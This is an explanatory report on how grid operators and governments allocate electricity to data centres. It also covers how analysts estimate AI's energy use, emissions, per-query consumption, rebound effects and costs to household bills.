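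Having data centres bring their own power plants adds to the supply, which none of the other rules does directly. But if the plant is 200 miles away, the grid may need a new line to carry the electricity, and if it opens two years after the data centre, everyone else is short of power in the meantime. SPP deals with the distance problem by offering a quick procedure for plants that serve only a particular large load and are no more than two substations away from it.

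An auction of connections would at least end the practice of applying in five places, because a winning bid costs money. The proceeds could also reduce household bills. PJM's planned emergency auction would buy new supply rather than sell connections. According to *FERC chair slams PJM 'mess'* (Howland, 2026), PJM postponed it at the end of September because FERC had approved only part of the plan and objected to how it shared the costs.

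Interruptible service looks the most promising of the six, because shortages are usually brief. If a grid can supply another 100 megawatts in all but 40 hours of the year, a data centre that can switch off for those hours can connect now instead of waiting for a new power plant, and it gives up less than 0.5% of its annual electricity. SPP began offering such a service in June 2026, for up to seven years while the customer arranges a permanent supply. As Foley & Lardner explains in *FERC Opens New Paths for Co-Located Loads in PJM*, FERC had already told PJM to offer something similar to data centres that share a site with a power plant, so that they don't have to wait for every grid upgrade.

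### Can a data centre turn itself down?

Interruptible service is useful only if data centres can cut their demand when asked. In May 2025 the start-up Emerald AI tested this in Phoenix, Arizona, with Oracle, Nvidia and the local utility. Its software controlled a cluster of 256 AI chips on a hot day when the city's electricity demand was near its peak. Some jobs carried a label showing how much delay they could tolerate, and the software slowed or paused those first. The cluster used 25% less power for three hours and still met the service standards set for the jobs.

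This shows that the method works, but on a small scale. If each chip drew 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the cooling, the cluster needed about 360 kilowatts and the cut was about 90. A grid operator with a shortage would want cuts of tens of megawatts from each of many sites, sometimes on several evenings in a row. Google has reduced the power used by its machine-learning work during three real grid events for a utility in Omaha, Nebraska. This is better evidence that companies will make such cuts in practice, although Google's announcement did not give the size of its cuts.

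A grid that can supply only 75 megawatts when it is most strained could still serve a 100-megawatt data centre, if the centre reliably cut its use by 25% at those times. Training AI models suits this arrangement better than answering users' questions, because a training run can pause and resume from a saved copy. Pausing still costs the operator money, because the chips cost far more than the electricity and bring in no revenue while idle. Many operators would rather run diesel generators, which also relieve the grid but pollute the air nearby.

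### Ireland and Singapore

Ireland has allowed almost no new data centre connections around Dublin since its energy regulator tightened the rules in November 2021. The grid operator, EirGrid, did not expect to offer new ones there until 2028. But data centres' share of Ireland's metered electricity rose from 14% in 2021 to 22% in 2024, according to the country's Central Statistics Office, as developers who already had contracts continued filling their buildings with computers. Some developers without contracts sought gas connections to generate their own power. In December 2025 the regulator set terms for new connections that require large data centres to provide generation or storage equal to their full demand.

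Singapore stopped approving new data centres in 2019, when it had little land and few sources of clean power. It began accepting applications again in 2022 and chose four proposals in 2023, totalling about 80 megawatts. The government judged them on their energy efficiency and what they would do for the economy. Meanwhile, the industry had expanded quickly in Johor, across the border in Malaysia.

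The restrictions in Ireland and Singapore protected both countries' grids, as intended, but were much weaker as limits on computing. Ireland's took years to affect consumption because it did not apply to connections already promised, and Singapore's moved a good deal of the construction a few miles north, to Malaysia.

### Could grid rules govern AI?

A government that wanted to slow AI down could try to use the grid. It already has the regulators, the meters and the power to disconnect people, and the queue for grid connections already delays many projects. But the queue delays all kinds of projects, not only AI. A utility's meter records megawatts, so 100 megawatts of video streaming looks the same on the bill as 100 megawatts of training. Inspectors might recognise a large training run using meters that take more frequent readings, but utilities do not install such meters for billing and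 have no duty to look for training runs.

A limit on megawatts would also loosen over time, because newer chips need less power for the same computing. If a 100-megawatt data centre replaced servers that need 1.4 kilowatts per H100-equivalent with ones that need 1.0, its computing power would grow by 40% and the grid operator would see no change in its power demand.

Developers who are refused a grid connection can generate their own power instead. xAI ran part of its first data centre in Memphis on portable gas turbines while it waited for more grid power. On-site power is often more expensive and more polluting, but a company that expects to earn billions from being early will pay for it. A strict queue may therefore mostly stop universities, hospitals and small firms, which cannot afford their own power stations. Companies can also build in another state or country, as they did in Johor.

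The law is also an obstacle, because FERC must ensure that transmission terms are just and reasonable and not unduly discriminatory. It doubted whether PJM could lawfully cut power first to data centres without their own supply, even though these centres plainly affect reliability. A rule that disconnected one data centre before another because its owner was training a dangerous model would be much harder to reconcile with FERC's duties. Legislators could change those duties, but they might as well regulate the model directly.

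### Ranking computing by its purpose

Some people would still like the grid to favour useful computing, and they have a reasonable case. If only 300 megawatts are available, an auction may give them to a company that generates advertisements, because it can pay more than a group of hospitals. First come, first served may give them to someone who applied two years ago. Neither result depends much on what the public would choose. Governments have also ranked users before. Brazil's quotas in 2001 were stricter for government offices than for farms, and utilities everywhere try to keep hospitals supplied during blackouts.

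A data centre is harder to rank than a hospital because it usually has no single known purpose. One cloud provider may serve a cancer laboratory, a bank and a gambling site from the same chips within the same minute. An official who gave the building a high rank for its medical work would also be giving that rank to the gambling site. Developers would soon describe every project as medical research, and too many projects would hold the top rank for it to be useful. The same priority inflation ruined the American ratings of 1941.

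Ranking whole categories also doesn't account for how much good additional electricity would do. Suppose medical computing already has 1,000 megawatts, and the next 50 would let researchers repeat simulations they have mostly finished. The same 50 megawatts might let a small town's factory open. Medicine is more important than the factory's products, but the extra electricity may do more good at the factory. A ranking by category leads to the wrong choice here, for much the same reason that a fixed energy price did in Kantorovich's workshop. Officials would need to know what one more megawatt is worth to each applicant, and applicants would have a strong incentive to mislead them.

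Singapore's selection of four winners suggests that officials can weigh what data centres are for when the choice is small and rare. The officials could read every proposal, and they chose which companies to admit without trying to rank each computation afterwards. Doing the same for hundreds of gigawatts in Texas would be much harder, because officials there have no shared goal, such as winning a war, that they could use to settle disagreements.

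A cruder ranking is more likely to work. States could rank homes and emergency services above all data centres, and require any data centre that wants an early connection to accept power cuts. The operator would then choose which jobs to pause, since it knows, or can ask its customers, which ones can wait. The software in Phoenix worked this way, and so did the navy when it divided its steel between destroyers. The regulator would only need to check that the data centre had cut its demand by the required amount in time.

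## Measuring how much of society's resources AI uses, 2019 to 2026

A meter can show whether one data centre cut its demand in time. No meter records what AI uses as a whole, so analysts have to estimate it. These are recent figures in terawatt-hours:

| | Recent use | Share of all electricity | Projection for 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| World, all data centres | 485 (2025) | 1.7% | About 1,000 |
| World, AI-focused data centres | About 155 (2025) | 0.5% | About 465 |
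| US, all data centres | 192 (2024) | 4.7% | 649 (range 521 to 843) |

The world figures come from the IEA, which estimated that data centres used about 1.5% of world electricity in 2024. The 2025 share uses the world total of 28,600 terawatt-hours from the IEA's *Global electricity demand growth set to accelerate*. *CO₂ emissions from data centres will rise by 70% by 2030* (Kitson, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the agency projected about 1,000 terawatt-hours for 2030. This is slightly above the 950 it had projected in April. Tech Jack Solutions' *IEA: AI Data Center Energy Demand Jumped 50% in 2025* gives the figure of 465 terawatt-hours for AI-focused centres. The IEA describes their growth as a tripling, which implies about 155 in 2025.

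The US figures come from Smith, Hubbard and colleagues (2026), in *United States Data Center Energy Usage Report*, a study by Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. They estimate that US data centres' electricity use grew by another 22% in 2025, to about 234 terawatt-hours. They expect data centres to take 11.8% of US electricity in 2030, with a range of 9.5 to 15.3%. AI servers, not counting their cooling, would account for 55% of data centres' electricity use that year.

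Even estimates for recent years differ widely. McCarthy (2026) reports that the Energy Institute, a professional body, estimated US data centres' electricity use at nearly 313 terawatt-hours in 2025, a third more than Berkeley Lab did. The institute also says this was nearly 40% of the world total, which implies a total of about 800 terawatt-hours, compared with the IEA's 485. Differences in what each estimate counts may explain part of the gap. Berkeley Lab, for example, leaves out cryptocurrency mining.

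### How analysts make the estimates

Berkeley Lab counts machines instead of reading meters:

1. It buys figures on shipments of servers and AI chips from market research firms.
2. It adds up the shipments of recent years to find how many machines are in use, assuming that an AI server lasts five years.
3. It estimates each type of machine's average power.
4. It multiplies that by the 8,760 hours in a year.
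5. It multiplies the result by a factor for cooling and other overheads, which is about 1.14 for AI equipment.

The third step is the weakest. Suppose an AI server draws 8 kilowatts when working and 2 when idle. If it trains models and works 80% of the time, it averages 6.8 kilowatts. If it answers users' questions and works only 20% of the time, because the operator has to keep enough servers for the busiest hour, it averages 3.2. Including overheads, the same machine would use about 68,000 kilowatt-hours a year in the first case and 32,000 in the second.

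Berkeley Lab's previous report, in 2024, assumed that servers answering questions worked 40% of the time. Smith and colleagues cut this to 20% or less after talking to industry experts, but they found hardly any measurements to check it against. Some experts also thought that idle servers in commercial use might draw half their maximum power, while an architect at a chip manufacturer supported the lab's figure of a fifth. The assumptions matter a good deal by 2030:

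| Change to the assumptions | US data centres in 2030 (TWh) |
|---|---|
| None | 649 |
| 15% fewer AI chips | 578 |
| AI servers last four years instead of five | 590 |
| 15% more custom AI chips | 664 |
| Servers answering questions are busier and draw more when idle | 782 |

Forecasts of chip sales are also unreliable. The number of AI chips expected in 2030 fell by as much as half between two editions of the data that the lab buys, while expected revenue rose, because manufacturers were moving to fewer, more powerful chips. An analyst who followed only the number of chips would have expected much lower electricity use.

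### Forecasts that missed in both directions

Electricity demand from data centres in the United States rose from 60–80 terawatt-hours around 2017 to 150–200 in 2023, according to the estimates that Smith and colleagues compare. Before the AI boom, several influential studies had argued that data centres' demand could stay roughly flat while they did more computing, as Gujral, Bhardwaj and colleagues (2026) recount in *Plateau That Never Comes*.

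The IEA then overestimated demand. In January 2024 it projected that demand would pass 1,000 terawatt-hours by 2026, according to techyes' *Data center ai crypto bitcoin mining electricity report iea*. If data centres' use grows as fast in 2026 as it did in 2025, it will reach only about 570 terawatt-hours. The IEA's total seems to have included cryptocurrency mining, but mining probably can't explain the whole gap.

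Forecasts for 2030 still disagree. In 2025 the IEA expected US data centres to use about 430 terawatt-hours in 2030, a third less than Berkeley Lab now expects. Combining the lab's US forecast with the IEA's forecast for the rest of the world gives a global total of nearly 1,200 terawatt-hours. The US Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI) has raised its range for US data-centre demand in 2030 by 60%, according to its *Powering Intelligence 2026* (2026).

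### One data centre, several answers

A single site is easier to count, but the answer still depends on the measure. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026, in *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026*, that the computers at Colossus 2 could draw 946 megawatts. At full load all year they would use:

946 MW × 8,760 hours ≈ 8.3 TWh

That much electricity would supply about 800,000 average US homes. It is 0.2% of US electricity and 1.7% of what the IEA estimates all data centres used in 2025. Adding 14% for cooling and other overheads raises the total to 9.4 terawatt-hours. If the computers average 70% of full power, that total falls to 6.6 terawatt-hours.

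The comparison with homes holds only for annual energy use. On a cold evening when each home draws 3 kilowatts, as in the example of the small town, 946 megawatts would supply just 315,000 homes. A data centre that runs steadily therefore accounts for a smaller share of demand at the peak hour than of energy used over the year, though it still adds to the peak.

National totals have the same ambiguity, because either average power or grid capacity can be accurately reported. Berkeley Lab expects data centres to use 649 terawatt-hours in 2030, an average of 74 gigawatts. But data centres typically use only about half of the grid capacity they reserve, so Smith and colleagues calculate that they would need 148 gigawatts of connections. In the lab's scenario with busier servers, electricity use rises by a fifth but the connections stay the same size, because the machines are the same.

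Data centres' share of growth in electricity use looks much more alarming than their share of the total. They used 1.7% of the world's electricity in 2025 but accounted for about 8% of that year's increase, and about half of the increase in the United States, according to Bloomberg's *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (2026). Smith and colleagues expect them to account for a third of US growth from 2024 to 2030. The share of growth is a useful measure because utilities have to build for growth, but it is unstable. If data centres used 70 units more and everyone else used 50 less, total use would grow by 20 units, and data centres would account for 350% of the growth.

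Location matters even more. The United States, Europe and China together account for about 85% of data centres' electricity consumption, according to The Star's *AI surge to double data centre electricity demand by 2030* (2025). The world average of 1.7% is a poor guide to Ireland, where data centres' share of electricity use was already 22% in 2024.

### Where to stop counting

Estimates of AI's energy use also depend on the system boundary, as those for shale oil did in the 1970s.

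Electricity statistics for data centres always leave out chip manufacturing. The electricity used to make a chip in Taiwan, for example, counts as Taiwanese industrial use. According to *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* (2026), a study of the language model BLOOM roughly doubled its estimate of training emissions by counting more than the electricity used for training, including equipment manufacturing.

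Training raises a similar problem for per-use figures, because its energy has to be divided among all the tokens the model generates over its lifetime. Suppose training a model took 0.30 terawatt-hours and its users generate 10 trillion tokens a day. Training then adds 0.3 kilowatt-hours to each million tokens if the developer retires the model after 100 days, but only 0.03 if it stays in use for 1,000 days. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* considers a company that spends $100,000 a year on a leading model, and finds that training makes up 32% to 56% of the company's AI emissions, depending on how many tokens the model produces in its lifetime. No developer of a leading model discloses that lifetime total.

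A grid operator's records would leave out electricity that data centres generate on site, but Berkeley Lab's method would include it because it counts the machines. About 30% of planned US data centre capacity is due to have its own power supply, nearly three-quarters of it from natural gas. Many of these projects may never open. The IEA found from satellite images that only about a fifth of the on-site gas projects had started clearing land or building. It also calculates that a site has to install 30 to 70% more generating capacity than it needs, so that it can keep running when a turbine fails or demand swings. A data centre that uses no grid electricity can therefore still use many turbines that would otherwise be available to other buyers.

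Carbon emissions involve two further choices. Suppose a data centre uses 100 megawatt-hours in a day on a grid that gets half its electricity from wind and half from gas plants, which emit 0.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide per megawatt-hour. There are three ways to count the day's emissions:

- At the grid's average, the data centre caused 20 tonnes.
- If the wind turbines were already producing all they could, the extra electricity came from gas, and the data centre caused 40.
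- If its owner bought certificates for 100 megawatt-hours of solar power generated somewhere else, its market-based account shows none.

The average suits dividing a country's existing emissions among users, because the shares add up to the total. Someone deciding whether to allow a new data centre needs the second figure, which measures what would change. Certificates reduce emissions only if the money leads to a solar farm that would not otherwise be built. A long-term contract that helps a developer borrow for construction can do that, but a certificate from a farm that opened ten years ago usually cannot.

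This distinction matters because of the electricity sources the IEA expects data centres to use. According to Kitson, the IEA projects that gas will provide about 60% of the electricity for US data centres in 2030 and coal nearly half of the electricity for AI data centres in China, while renewables will meet around 70% of data centres' needs in the European Union. It expects emissions from data centres worldwide to rise by 70% as their electricity use doubles.

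### Energy per query

Figures for a single query vary even more than national totals. In 2019 Emma Strubell and colleagues published early estimates of the emissions from training language models. *Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recounts that two years later David Patterson and colleagues used Google's own data on its chips, buildings and electricity supply, and arrived at a figure 88 times lower than one of those estimates. Outsiders' estimates still tend to be too high. Tests on a few machines can overstate the energy a query uses by 4 to 20 times, because large providers process many requests together and reuse earlier calculations.

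Companies have begun to publish their own figures. In 2025 Google reported that the median text prompt in its Gemini app used 0.24 watt-hours, about as much as a 40-watt bulb uses in 22 seconds. The figure included idle machines and cooling but left out training and non-text prompts. Outside researchers have estimated that the most energy-intensive models use more than 29 watt-hours for a long prompt, over a hundred times Google's median.

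The median electricity use per prompt does not help much in estimating the total. If 90 prompts out of 100 use 0.24 watt-hours each and the other ten use 24 each, the median is 0.24 but the average is about 2.6. Multiplying the median by the number of prompts would miss about nine-tenths of the electricity.

The IEA calculates that replacing every conventional internet search with a simple AI text query would use less than 4 terawatt-hours a year. That is under 3% of what AI-focused data centres used in 2025. Most of these centres' electricity must therefore go to heavier work, such as training, making videos, reasoning through long problems and running agents, rather than to short chatbot questions.

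*Estimating GHG Emissions from AI Use* recommends that providers publish the electricity each model uses per token and the region where it runs, because companies that buy AI services now have to guess. In its example of $100,000 in spending, an estimate based on spending alone gives 13.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide, while figures from the provider would give 3.2 to 4.5. Providers reply that such data would reveal how efficiently they run their models. That concern is reasonable for the details of their software, but less so for a yearly total.

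### What the law requires

The European Union has required large data centres to report their energy use since 2024, and its AI Act makes developers of general-purpose models document the energy each model used. A developer that does not know this figure may estimate it from the amount of computation. Regulators receive this documentation, but it is generally not public.

The United States has only begun to collect such data. In March the EIA (2026) announced voluntary pilot studies of 196 companies in Texas, Washington state and the area around Washington, D.C. It asked each company about the energy sources, electricity consumption and servers of at least one data centre. The agency's head told two senators that the pilots were a necessary step towards a mandatory national survey. Senator Elizabeth Warren's office (2026) said the pilots would finish by the end of September.

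A mandatory survey would settle disputes like the one between Berkeley Lab and the Energy Institute. Operators would also have to report how much power their AI servers draw before we could calculate AI's share of each building's electricity use.

### Jevons and cheaper computing

Engineers often answer concerns about AI's electricity use by pointing out how quickly the electricity needed for each task is falling. The classic reply is Jevons's argument about coal in *The Coal Question* (1865). He wrote that Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal they needed for a tonne of iron to less than a third, and that their total coal consumption had then grown tenfold between 1830 and 1863. Iron became cheaper, so people bought more of it and ironmakers opened more furnaces.

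Total energy use is the energy per task multiplied by the number of tasks. If the energy per task halves, the total falls unless people do at least twice as many tasks. The rebound effect is economists' term for the extra use that the saving causes. In a small rebound, a driver with a more efficient car may drive a little further and still buy less petrol. Jevons described a rebound of more than 100%, in which the extra use exceeds the saving and total consumption rises.

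The figures for AI fit this pattern. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has fallen at least tenfold a year, yet AI-focused data centres used 50% more electricity in 2025. If both figures describe the same kind of work, the centres did at least 15 times as much of it. The main providers reported three times as many active users, so the average user would have accounted for about five times as much work. This calculation is rough because the centres also train models.

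Growth alone does not show that efficiency caused it. AI models also became much more useful, and people might have used them more even if the energy per task had stayed the same. Electricity is a small part of the cost of running AI. In the EngGPT2 example, a GPU costs €2 an hour and draws 0.7 kilowatts, so electricity at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour comes to about 7 cents an hour, or 3.5% of the cost. Saving electricity alone would hardly lower the price of AI. But better software usually saves chip time as well, which lowers the price a great deal, so a large rebound is plausible.

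Data centres provide the best evidence against treating Jevons's pattern as a law. Eric Masanet and colleagues estimated in 2020 that the world's data centres did about 550% more computing in 2018 than in 2010 but used only about 6% more energy. Companies had moved work from half-empty server rooms to large, efficient sites. Efficiency gains can keep up with demand for years, although they stopped doing so once AI arrived.

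Gujral and colleagues argue that companies use real improvements to suggest that the whole system is becoming sustainable. They examined reports from Google, Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and the data centre operator Equinix, and found no commitment to limit total use. Their criticism is fair, because a company that halves its energy per query has not shown that its total is falling. But they go too far in saying that anyone who wants more data centres must show that the expansion reduces total burdens. That test doesn't count what people gain, so a new hospital would fail it too.

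### Money and household bills

Measuring AI's use of resources in money captures some that electricity figures miss, but the result depends on which sum is used. Five large technology companies invested more than $400 billion in 2025, and the IEA expected them to invest 75% more in 2026. That would be about $700 billion, or more than 2% of US GDP of roughly $30 trillion, although they spend some of it abroad. Yet the economist Jason Furman estimated in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026) that building data centres had raised US GDP by only about 0.3%, or 0.6% including the effect of the accompanying stock market boom.

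Both figures can be right. If a company spends $100 billion on a data centre and $70 billion of that goes on imported chips, at most $30 billion adds directly to American output. GDP also doesn't show what the country gave up. If an electrician leaves a housing project to work on a data centre for the same wage, GDP may not change, but there will be fewer homes. Investment is therefore a better guide than GDP to the resources AI uses, although GDP is the better guide to how much the economy grew.

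Household bills come closer to measuring what other people lose. Senator Warren's office argues that utilities spend billions on equipment for data centres and recover the cost from everyone in the region. The IEA replies that data centres need not raise prices, and a simple example shows why. Suppose a grid costs $1,000 million a year to run and delivers 10 terawatt-hours, so customers pay 10 cents per kilowatt-hour. A data centre then adds 2 terawatt-hours:

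| Extra yearly cost of serving the data centre | Average price per kWh |
|---|---|
| None, because the grid has room | 8.3 cents |
| $200 million | 10 cents |
| $400 million | 11.7 cents |

Studies have found both effects. Ryan Wiser and colleagues at Berkeley Lab reported in 2025 that from 2019 to 2024, prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more, which fits a period when many grids had spare capacity. Also in 2025, PJM's market monitor calculated that existing and expected data centres had added $9.3 billion to the cost of a single capacity auction, in a region where supply was getting tight. That is about $140 for each of the 67 million people PJM serves, though businesses pay part of it. The Berkeley Lab result is a poor guide to the next few years in places that have used up their spare capacity.

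### Who gives something up

AI's share of electricity use does not show who loses out. Colossus 2's 8.3 terawatt-hours could come from gas that a fertiliser factory wanted, or could require a grid upgrade that pensioners pay for. People may also lose out through competition for other goods. The IEA reports a shortage of the fast memory that AI chips need, and expects it to last until at least the end of 2027. It also reports that orders for gas turbines rose 70% in 2025. Somebody buying a laptop, or a country trying to replace an old coal plant, may lose more from the AI boom than a household does through its electricity bill.

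Data centres' share of electricity use also does not show whether that use is worthwhile. If AI helps factories and power companies save energy, as the IEA thinks it could, the savings appear in those companies' energy use rather than the data centres'. The IEA estimates that known AI applications, if companies adopted them widely, could save over 13 exajoules (about 3,600 terawatt-hours) of energy of all kinds a year by 2035. These savings are only potential, whereas data centres are already using the electricity.

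The most direct way to measure what AI takes from others is to compare what happened with what would have happened without it. PJM's monitor could do this, by recalculating the auction without the data centres' demand, because it had every power plant's offer. Nobody has comparable records for memory chips, transformers or electricians.
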